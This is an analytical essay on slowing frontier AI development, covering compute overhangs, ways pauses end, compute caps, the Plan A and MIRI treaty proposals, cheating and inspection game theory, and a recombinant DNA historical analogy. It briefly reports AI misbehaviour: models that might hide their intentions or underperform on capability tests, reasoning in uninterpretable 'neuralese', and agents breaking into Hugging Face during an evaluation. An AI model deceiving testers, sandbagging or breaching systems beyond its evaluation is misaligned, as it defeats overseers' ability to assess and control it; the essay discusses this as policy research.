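Gan assumes an exponent of 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave its value open. To estimate it, researchers would need to find out whether the same gain in capability is more dangerous when it happens faster. A rough estimate would be enough, because in Gan's scenario total step hazard would have to rise by about a quarter to cancel the benefit of an early pause.

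Researchers could start by counting the serious faults found after each past release and comparing large or hurried advances with small or slow ones. The comparison would be hard to interpret because recent models are both more capable and more widely used, and either could increase the number of faults people find.

An experiment could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could plant known faults in a series of models, then give one team every model in order and another team only the oldest and the newest. If both teams had the same total working time and the second team missed many more faults in the newest model, skipping generations would be dangerous in itself. A second experiment could keep the models the same and vary the deadline and the number of testers. If twice as many testers did the job in half the time, developers could offset a faster pace by hiring. But some checks might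 need months of observation however many people took part, and developers catching up quickly would have to shorten or skip them.

Better evidence on safety research could make the exponent matter less. Under Gan's assumed research productivity, a 12-month pause near the start that moves compute from capability research to safety work cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 20 per cent, even though the laboratory returns to its full research share afterwards. This drop is far larger than any increase or decrease in the table.

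## Can a slowdown be ended without a jump?

Capabilities jump after a slowdown only if the restriction ends suddenly and developers can quickly use what they have stored up. Stein-Perlman's essay for AI Impacts treats both conditions as necessary. Governments have little influence over how fast engineers can use spare chips, but they can plan how a restriction ends.

### How pauses end

The simplest way to end a slowdown is to have the rule lapse on a set date unless the government renews it. A rule can also end when developers meet a condition, such as passing a safety test. Governments may repeal it because attitudes have changed, or because a rival country's success alarms them, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed Americans in 1957. Courts may strike it down. Companies may also evade a rule still in force by moving abroad or training in secret. Evasion gets easier as more people own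 enough chips to exceed a fixed limit. Stein-Perlman thinks a ceiling on training compute could plausibly disappear suddenly, but considers this far from inevitable.

Some pauses become permanent. Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was meant to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 eventually led to a lasting ban on tests in the atmosphere. Heninger doubts that governments would fully lift a ban on AI, because officials tend to tighten rules after a scare and seldom loosen them all the way. It is still legal to build a nuclear power station in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

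A ratchet would reduce the jump, since partly lifting a ban releases only part of the surplus. But an overhang could help make a pause permanent. The longer training stops, the larger the jump officials expect from a restart, and the harder it is for them to approve one. Developers might also never meet a condition for restarting, such as proving that a new model is safe, because a model could hide its intentions during tests.

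An indefinite pause would deprive the world of whatever medicines and economic growth better AI would have brought. It would also get harder to enforce. As chips and methods improved, small companies and eventually individuals would be able to do dangerous training runs, and governments could stop them only with increasingly intrusive surveillance. Dean Ball, who signed the 2026 pacing letter, says in a passage reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most signatories he knows have in mind something much milder, a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

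### A ceiling that rises in steps

Stein-Perlman advises anyone who proposes a ceiling to think about when it will end and what will follow. He would prefer safety audits of training runs, or perhaps a gradually rising ceiling, to a ceiling that simply expires.

The choice of speed involves a trade-off. In the earlier example of a two-year halt, a developer ends up with enough chips for a training run 11 times as large as its last. Suppose the ceiling then rises by a factor of $g$ each year while the developer's stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. The developer uses up its surplus after $t$ years, where

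$$g^t = 11 \times 3.3^t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{\ln 11}{\ln (g/3.3)}$$

If the ceiling rises fivefold a year, the rate at which training compute grew before the halt, the surplus takes almost six years to use up. Governments would have to enforce the ceiling throughout against companies that could already exceed it. If the ceiling rises tenfold a year, the surplus is gone in a little over two years, but training compute grows twice as fast as it did before the halt.

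A ceiling on compute also doesn't limit the gains from methods researchers found during the halt. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, then after a two-year halt a run as large as the last one before it would have nine times the effective compute, which is about ten months of ordinary growth in one step. Avoiding that step would require a first ceiling of about a ninth of the pre-halt record. Ho's tenfold estimate would require a hundredth, so it is hard to know where to set the first ceiling.

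A ceiling on measured capability would cover both chips and methods, but companies might train their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, suggests that auditors could catch this by giving models extra training on the tested tasks and by reviewing the company's research for signs of cheating.

### Fewer chips to store up

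Governments could also limit the number of chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) suggests banning new data centres and chip factories at first, and letting capability rise slowly through better software. If the agreement then collapsed, it would do less damage because there would be no large stock of unused compute. This order also keeps more options open. Governments can build more compute later, though it takes a while, but they would be very reluctant to destroy compute they had already built.

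However, progress through software may be harder to make safe. A company with plenty of chips can run a huge model that writes out its reasoning in readable words, but one short of chips has more reason to use a smaller model that reasons in "neuralese", strings of numbers people can't interpret. Software is also easier to steal than a data centre, and a secret stock of chips gives a bigger advantage when everybody else's stock has stopped growing. Customers and safety researchers would also have to share a fixed supply of chips.

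Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first but is unsure which approach is safer. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A also favoured heavy restrictions on compute supply and thought that in many scenarios these alone would buy 15 to 30 years.

### Compute for customers and safety work

A third approach leaves the supply of chips alone and restricts what companies do with them. In the simplest version that the AI Futures Project describes, companies must use all their compute to serve customers. This stops frontier training, but companies might generate training data in advance and keep it until the rule ends. A milder version reserves at least 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for capability research.

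Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would then be helping its competitors as well. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, made a more specific proposal for the same group in November. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, classify each as capability research or something else, and regularly publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Capability research would include experiments, data generation, training and any internal use of AI that supports them. In their example disclosure, capability research takes up 64 per cent of a company's compute,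 while customers get 19 per cent and other research 4 per cent.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In Gan's takeoff model, cutting the research share from 50 to 15 per cent throughout the takeoff period has a similar effect, delaying the end of that period by about seven months. A cap starting in January 2027 would probably begin before takeoff does. Larsen and Dean call the year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

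Lifting the cap all at once would also cause a jump. Using Gan's elasticity, a company that went back from 15 to 64 per cent would do research about twice as fast. If regulators instead raised the cap in steps to 20, 27, 36, 48 and 64 per cent, each step would speed up research by only about 16 per cent. The auditors would already have the records needed to check each step.

Such a cap would cost companies less than a halt because they would keep earning money. But the AI Futures Project objects that any fixed share adds most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, when time is less valuable than it will be later. For the long term, the group prefers a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1 per cent a month. Companies could then speed up whenever they had good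 evidence that doing so was safe, so surplus hardware would not all come into use on a single date. But companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

### Plan A's surplus

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, every country first declares its compute, and the whole world stops training new models during long negotiations. Training then resumes under "total research transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms.

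*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), whose author helped write the plan, describes a scenario in which both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate from the early 2030s. They pause in the mid-2030s, once AI matches the best human experts. They keep this AI in guarded data centres and use it to work on alignment. They let AI advance again in 2040, but Astral Codex Ten would accept waiting until 2100 if AIs that had proved trustworthy said they needed the time.

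A long pause has its own risks. The agreement behind it might not last. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Inspectors might also miss about 1.5 per cent of existing chips, and the planners estimate that a secret project using them could reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than ten years.

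Countries keep building data centres during the slowdown, so the surplus could become very large. Forethought calculates from the plan's growth rates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement failed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as it would have been without the plan, so one that would have taken a year might take two weeks. If the agreement failed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and might take less than a day.

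With Gan's elasticity, the same compute gives speedups of 10 and 100 times, so the year would shrink to about five weeks or four days. Both calculations ignore experiments that take a fixed time however many chips a company has, and such experiments make an explosion in a single day hard to believe. Even so, a cheater would also have the advantage of using published algorithms that the agreement had banned.

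In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says that if the deal breaks down, he wants countries to destroy the data centres built after it, so that everyone returns roughly to where they started. In Plan A, the United States therefore puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China puts its own in Canada. Chips also stop working unless they receive regular encrypted messages from the other country. The planners call this "mutually assured compute destruction".

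Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. It might take days to detect a violation, and in that time the cheater could have copied its models and methods elsewhere. The government that had kept its word would have to accept losing its own data centres and the factories and robots that could rebuild them, which by then would make up most of its physical economy. It might also end up weaker relative to its rival. In the plan's scenario for 2040, China has more than half as much compute as the United States. If both sides lost everything except older chips kept in storage, China would have a tenth as much.

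How much this matters depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Forethought concedes that a faster explosion hardly makes things worse if the ordinary one is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone. But if that risk is 10 per cent and compute shortages would otherwise prevent an explosion, the surplus could greatly increase the danger. The planners give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Even then, Kokotajlo thinks it would carry about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe.

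### MIRI's agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes stopping earlier, before AI can automate AI research. The agreement would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is over the proposed limit. People could go on using existing models, but research that brings superintelligence closer would be illegal.

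The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Inspectors would track new chips, but factories could keep making them, so hardware could accumulate here too. The ban on research would keep new methods from accumulating, whereas Plan A's transparency would make any new methods available to everyone. The member countries could end the agreement by gradually raising the compute limits while it was still in force.

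Scher and colleagues acknowledge considerable drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and secrets might leak through inspections. Companies and investors would lose money, and authoritarian governments might abuse the new controls. But the researchers think a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

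### What a rival does with the time

The AI Futures Project puts China's catch-up time at about a year, even though it estimates the American lead at only four to eight months. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* explains how both could be true. A follower does its own research but also learns from the leader, for example by copying its methods. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. If its own research runs at a constant speed $a$, and copying closes a fraction $\delta$ of the capability gap each month, an initial gap $G$ lasts for

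$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. Gan's full example also lets research speed up as compute grows and models improve. He sets the lead at six months and the catch-up time at 12, following the AI Futures Project, and finds that copying must then supply about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

A country that slows down alone has to stay ahead, and some domestic rules increase the danger. In Gan's example, a race between two countries carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. Limiting the leader's monthly risk raises this to 97 per cent, because the limit slows the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up with a very dangerous model. If the leader instead uses 5 per cent of its compute for capability research and 25 per cent for safety, the chance falls to 41 per cent. This assumes that whichever country finishes first can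 end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the chance is 86 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for the race.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but a country that cheats can use all the compute it has gained since the pause began. A follower that starts cheating on the first day needs 12 months to reach the frontier where the leader stopped. After a year of compliance it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to catch a cheater would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

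Gan uses a simple game to work out when governments would stop cooperating. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race, and a country that cheats without a timely response gets 3.2. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of $m$ times a month. If the cheater needs $w$ months to catch up, it escapes discovery for long enough with probability $e^{-mw}$. Compliance is the better choice when

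$$2.5 \ge 3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1\,(1 - e^{-mw}), \qquad\text{or}\qquad mw \ge \ln\frac{2.2}{1.5} \approx 0.383$$

Inspections reduce each country's payoff by $27m$, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an $m$ above $1.5/27 \approx 0.056$. Both limits can be met only while $w$ is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which voluntary cooperation no longer holds.

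| Change to Gan's example | Cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | to month 18.9 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | to month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | to month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the leader's level of safety research | to month 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | to month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | never |
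| Countries face the takeoff model's own risks | months 6.1 to 10.4 |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer and therefore more valuable to both countries, not by slowing a cheater down. With cheaper inspections, cooperation holds until the game ends at month 31.8. The game ends there because the planned pause lasts 36 months, and a country that started cheating later could not catch up before the pause was over.

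In the last row, each government believes that a race would probably be catastrophic. So for the first six months, the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than join the race, and a follower that knows this has no reason to fear being caught. Later, safety research done during the pause makes a race survivable enough that the leader's threat to race becomes believable.

The dates depend on payoffs and inspection costs that Gan chose for illustration, and he says the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The game has no false alarms, and it always gives the follower 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. It also treats being overtaken at the frozen frontier as a decisive loss, although in the underlying model the leader could restart on schedule and still finish first. At the minimum level of inspection, a country that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

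The shrinking catch-up time depends on a simpler assumption, that compute keeps growing during the pause. A freeze on chips would keep the surplus small and, in Gan's model, would also stop the catch-up time from shrinking. Plan A instead lets compute grow. Its final pause lasts five years, China gains compute relative to the United States, and published algorithms remove much of the American lead. In Gan's example, a follower with equal compute and a six-month lag needs 4.4 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but only 1.2 months two years later. Plan A's inspectors would therefore have to be much faster than Gan's, who take an average of 31 months to find a cheater at the start of his pause.

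## What must the extra time produce to be worth having?

Suppose the United States and China agreed on a slowdown, neither cheated, and it ended gradually. Both countries would still have gone without the benefits of better AI for a year or more. In Gan's model an early pause lowers the risk slightly even if nobody learns anything from it, but most supporters of a delay expect much more. They expect researchers to use the time to make later models safer. A delay has achieved this if it passes three tests:

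- People did safety work during the delay.
- The work would not have come as soon without the delay.
- The work made AI less dangerous after development resumed.

"As soon" here refers to the stage AI has reached, not the date. Suppose researchers will finish a reliable test for deceptive models in March 2028 whatever happens, and the first model that badly needs testing is due in January 2028. A one-year delay moves the model to January 2029, so the test arrives ten months before the model instead of two months after it. The delay deserves credit for that, but it would deserve much less if the company could have had the test by December 2027 simply by hiring more people.

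### Time as a multiplier

In *Ways to buy time*, Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen (2022) concluded that more alignment researchers should work on delaying AI instead of on alignment itself. They reasoned that a delay gives everyone working on safety more time. If 300 people work on alignment, a one-month delay gives them 300 more months of labour in total, so someone who brought about that delay would contribute as much as by doing research for 25 years.

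Critics replied with their own head count, which assumed that 300 people worked on alignment in 2022 and 30,000 on making AI more capable. Both figures are guesses. On these numbers, one more alignment researcher would increase the alignment effort by 1/300. To do equally well by slowing AI down, the same person would have to offset the work of 100 capability researchers. An adviser who persuades a government might manage this, but most people wouldn't.

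This objection is about how individuals should spend their careers, so it doesn't count against a delay that governments have already decided on. A more serious problem is that the multiplier's value depends on the research it multiplies, and some people think that research would stall.

### Would alignment research stall?

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that alignment depends on feedback. Engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first attempt, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and try again. A pause would confine researchers to existing models. In 2023 that meant GPT-4, which Belrose thought they could already align well, so they would have had little left to learn from it.

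She also doubts that a rule could stop capability research and leave alignment research alone. Training models on people's ratings of their answers made the models both better behaved and more useful. If safety researchers needed government approval for such experiments, a pause could slow their work.

She cites the period before GPT-3's release in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. By her account, MIRI has since admitted that its efforts failed, and most researchers now consider another large programme from those years irrelevant to modern systems. She expects a pause to bring a similar "winter", in which mistaken theories become orthodoxy because nobody can test them.

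The comparison is imperfect because researchers had no capable language model before 2020, whereas during a pause they would keep the best ones built so far. MIRI may also have failed because alignment is very hard, in which case researchers would need more time. Belrose's own optimism rests on the fact that a neural network, unlike a brain, is a "white box" whose internal workings researchers can read and change. They could keep doing this with existing models throughout a pause.

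Researchers also have more to study in existing models than Belrose expected. According to OpenAI, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. But she may still be right that some failures appear only in stronger models, so studying today's models would not reveal them.

### What different kinds of work need

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2026) that the extra time should mainly go to alignment research done largely by AI. He argues that human researchers are so scarce and slow that relying on them to solve a hard version of the problem would require a very long delay. Automated research needs capable models and a lot of compute to run them, so a rule that took away either would defeat its own purpose.

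Other work needs calendar time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want to use a pause to make some people much more intelligent, so that they can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop the method and create the enhanced people, who would then do the research at the speed of a biological brain. AI could speed up the first step but not the last. Copying human brains into software would remove that speed limit, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on such copying. Laws and inspection systems also take time to set up, though a year or two might be enough for some.

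Much of the remaining work needs only people and compute. Researchers can study how existing models work, or test them for faults, without a pause or a stronger model. A company could do more of this now by moving chips from customers to safety research, so only results it could not have achieved that way should count as benefits of a delay.

Gan models the difference by treating safety knowledge as a stock $S$ that protects against every later model:

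$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = 0.086\,a\left(\frac12 + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the hazard rate from the earlier discussion of state and step hazard, and knowledge scales all of it down. The share of compute that goes to safety research, $s$, is normally 5 per cent. Research productivity is $a$, and Gan's fit to other people's forecasts gives $a = 1$. At that value, a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard.

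Half of the learning in the second equation needs no dedicated compute, for example because the laboratory learns from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns to compute. Doubling the compute for safety research therefore speeds up learning by only about 20 per cent, and a twentyfold increase makes it 2.7 times as fast. If this is roughly right, extra compute cannot replace much of the extra time.

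Suppose the laboratory raises the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent by taking resources from serving customers, and does not slow down at all. The chance of catastrophe, calculated from Gan's formulas, falls from 75 to about 46 per cent. If the laboratory also cuts capability research enough to finish a year late, the chance falls to about 16 per cent. The delay accounts for about half of the total improvement.

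What the laboratory does during a delay matters just as much. The table shows a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. Capability then rises as it would have without the pause, but a year later, so only safety knowledge can lower the risk. Gan gives the figures of 40, 15 and 9 per cent, and the other two follow from his formulas.

| Use of the year | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
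| Safety research achieves nothing | 76% |
| All compute serves customers | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5 per cent of compute | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the compute freed by the pause | 15% |
| All compute goes to safety research | 9% |

The simplest pause the AI Futures Project describes corresponds to the second row. It is the easiest to inspect, but in this model it wastes most of the opportunity.

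### Early or late?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) advises saving the pause until developers have built an AGI but not yet deployed it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before then, he argues, researchers can't know which design will matter and have to work on its predecessors. Once the system exists, they can run it under tight restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their own work.

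Bostrom expects this to produce a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress. By then researchers would have solved the easiest problems, and progress would continue at roughly the old rate for several years before becoming very slow. In his calculations, the best pause therefore often lasts between a few months and a few years. In some scenarios it is even better to hurry through the earlier stages to reach the productive period sooner.

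He also argues against fixing the length of the pause in advance. In one version of his model, researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth. A system with an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test 80 per cent of the time. Researchers can usually use the tests to distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best policy is to launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after failures.

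Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues, in Gan's summary, that slowing capability gains now could provide a year or two for alignment, testing, and research into what happens inside models. Amodei also says that current models have already made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, his disagreement with Belrose is partly about timing, because researchers now have the stronger models that in 2023 she wanted them to study.

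Gan's model allows a comparison between early and late pauses. If development afterwards repeats the path it would have followed, the hazard saved by one extra month is approximately

$$v = mA - w$$

where $m$ is the knowledge gained in the month, $A$ is the total hazard still ahead, and $w$ is the hazard of keeping the current model for a month. At the start of the takeoff period, with the usual safety share, this comes to $0.086 \times 1.386 - 0.002 = 0.117$. Later on there is less hazard left to prevent and the current model is more dangerous. The value of a month turns negative at month 15.9 of 18.

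Waiting could be better if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, or if early findings stop applying to later models. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause in which the freed compute goes to safety research.

| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
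| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both conditions hold, and even then the gain is three percentage points. Bostrom might answer that the burst he expects is much larger than a threefold improvement. But in Gan's scenario, a quarter of the danger has already been incurred by month 15. A pause at that point could not undo it, so the risk would be at least 29 per cent even if research during the pause were infinitely productive.

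The two models disagree because they assume the danger arises at different times. In Bostrom's, the catastrophe happens when developers launch the system, so they can examine it first without much risk. In Gan's, danger builds up from the first AI model onwards. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence for Gan's view, since it happened during an evaluation. But the agents there could reach an outside company, and Bostrom assumes much tighter confinement.

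The "early" pause in Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering, which is quite late by the standards of the 2023 debate. The scenario therefore doesn't support stopping at GPT-4. Carlsmith prefers setting safety standards at each new level of capability to choosing a single moment to pause. Developers who met the standards could get approval for the next step. Carlsmith expects the first few years of extra time to be the most valuable.

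### How much safer must each year make us?

Waiting has a cost even if the pause works perfectly, because people keep dying of other causes while it lasts. Civilisation also remains exposed to dangers such as war and engineered diseases, which a safe superintelligence might reduce. Bostrom and Carlsmith both compare these losses with the fall in AI risk. A simplified version of the comparison starts with the chance of reaching the benefits of safe AI after waiting $t$ years:

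$$(1 - P(t))\,e^{-rt}$$

Here $P$ is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe when developers launch it, and $r$ is the yearly rate of loss from everything else. Waiting raises the overall chance as long as

$$-\frac{dP}{dt} > r(1 - P)$$

Bostrom counts only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average, so the annual death rate $r$ is 2.5 per cent. If the risk from AI is 50 per cent, another year must lower it by at least 1.25 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high and uses 0.75 per cent, which lowers the requirement to about 0.4 points. For the survival of civilisation he uses 0.1 per cent a year, and the requirement falls to 0.05 points.

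The answer depends a good deal on whether future generations are counted. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out, and he does not offer his results as policy advice. On his assumptions, superintelligence could extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk of death below 97 per cent. Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future people in a decision that could affect all of them.

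His own rough requirement is that the risk fall by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. He thinks alignment research could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades. In Gan's scenario, a year-long pause with the usual safety share would lower the risk by one percentage point even if research were only about 5 per cent as productive as the fitted value.

It leaves out several costs that worry Carlsmith more. Enforcing a pause could concentrate power in one government or one international project, or let authoritarian countries catch up. He supports restraint only while its benefits exceed such costs, so he rejects demands for something like a formal proof of safety before AI development continues. He also disagrees with people who would stop working on alignment and campaign only for a ban.

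### What a regulator could promise

A government may want to guarantee a particular level of safety as well as improve the odds. Gan asks what it would take to meet two conditions at once. The first is that the monthly hazard stays under a ceiling, which he sets at 0.0492 for three leading companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. The second is that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late, since a rival could overtake after that.

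Without any safety knowledge, the final model in his scenario has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times, because $2^{5.8} \approx 57$. If the laboratory gives all its compute to safety research and $a = 1$, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30. The lowest productivity at which the laboratory could possibly finish in time is

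$$a = \frac{17.2}{30} \approx 0.57$$

If the laboratory's productivity is below 57 per cent of the fitted value, no plan can keep both promises. Pausing at a different time or changing the order of the research doesn't help, because it still can't produce the knowledge quickly enough.

Reaching 0.57 doesn't show that a workable plan exists, because the calculation assumes that safety research uses all the compute for 30 months, which leaves none for building the final model. The calculation also omits step hazard. Gan therefore describes a plan that would work, which he calls "learn-then-replay". The laboratory uses all its compute for safety research for the first 12 months. It then follows its original development path a year late and gives all spare compute to safety.

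The spare compute comes from the overhang. Compute quadruples during the first year, so the research that used to take half of the laboratory's compute now takes an eighth, and the other seven eighths can go to safety. The laboratory could instead use this surplus to catch up rapidly, so somebody has to hold it to its old pace.

This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario at the fitted productivity. Customers get nothing until month 30, but compute and services then grow so quickly that customers lose only 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value, Gan can neither find a plan that keeps both promises nor rule one out.

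Better evidence about productivity would greatly reduce what customers lose under the promises. A regulator who could be sure that $a$ was at least 1 would need only 7.5 months of full-time safety research at the start, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent of five-year value. But all of this assumes that what researchers learn from early models keeps protecting people from later ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value, productivity must be higher than the fitted estimate for the plan to work.

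### If research achieves nothing

The same rules can do harm if safety research is useless. In that case, compute floors, which reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, produce the 5.4-point rise in risk already described for Gan's steady slowdown.

Another option is to require companies to use older models for their AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests a lag of nine months, but Gan uses 21 months so that the rule uses up one year of lead, as the other options do. The 21-month lag raises the risk by 16.8 points if safety research achieves nothing. The lag slows research most when models have recently improved fastest, which happens near the end of the takeoff period, so the laboratory spends most of the extra time with its most dangerous models.

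Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in this sense. Researchers can count papers or show that a method makes a model behave better on a test, but they don't know how much those papers or methods lower the chance of catastrophe. Their general impressions aren't much of a guide. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 post by a pause advocate who had become warier of pausing, recalls that researchers sounded optimistic about alignment until shortly before news of the Hugging Face break-in, and that the mood then changed within weeks.

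Gan derives his fitted value from the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety rules could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. He treats those rules as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive research must be to achieve that reduction. If the forecasters had guessed 60 per cent instead of 40, the same calculation would give a productivity of about 0.42, and no plan could fulfil both promises.

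## Did halts in other fields produce safety work?

Without a direct measurement of how productive safety research is, the next best evidence comes from other fields where scientists and engineers stopped risky work and later resumed it. What they did in between is well documented in some cases. The halts in recombinant DNA research, research on dangerous pathogens and space shuttle flights can be used to examine whether people did safety work during a halt, whether that work would have come as soon anyway, and whether it made things safer afterwards.

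### Recombinant DNA

By 1974, biologists could splice DNA from one organism into another. They had put frog DNA into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, which copied it along with its own. That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The other would join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours. Berg and his colleagues feared that such bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread.

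Eleven scientists signed the letter, including some who wanted to do these experiments themselves. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records protests from many others, but says that everyone observed the moratorium.

The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. Their statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), recommended that most of the work resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this advice into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

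The most original idea to come out of Asilomar was biological containment, which meant using bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. Laboratories already had sealed cabinets and filtered air, but these bacteria would be safe even if somebody spilled them. For riskier experiments, the NIH wanted evidence that no more than one cell in 100 million would preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory, either by surviving or by passing it on.

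Some people at Asilomar talked of having such a strain within weeks. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, needed about a year. He started with bacteria that could not make a component of their own cell walls, so they should have burst wherever that component was not supplied. Some survived by coating themselves in slime, so he had to disable the genes for that too. He named the result χ1776, for the bicentenary of American independence. His patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, mentions that the fragile cells also make recombinant DNA easier to recover.

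Curtiss's weakened bacterium is a clear case of safety work that a restriction brought forward, since such a strain had little other use. But he did most of the work after the full halt had ended. By then the rules allowed certain experiments only with such a strain, and the biologists who wanted to do those experiments were eager for him to finish.

### Was the danger real?

Researchers used χ1776 for some important early work. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used it to clone the rat gene for insulin, and the next year a Harvard group used it to make bacteria that produced a precursor of insulin. But researchers found the strain exasperating because it grew slowly and died easily, as it was meant to. As the NIH relaxed its rules from 1979 onwards, most researchers went back to sturdier bacteria, so χ1776 was in demand for only a few years.

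The sturdier bacteria proved harmless enough. Most laboratories used a strain called K-12, which had lived in test tubes since the 1920s. The University of Georgia's *Escherichia coli strains and the NIH Guidelines* explains that K-12 has a defective outer membrane and lacks the coating it would need to attach to the gut. In 1977, infectious disease experts meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. Curtiss, who had pressed for a wider halt in 1974, reached much the same view in 1977 after spending a long time trying to kill the bacteria.

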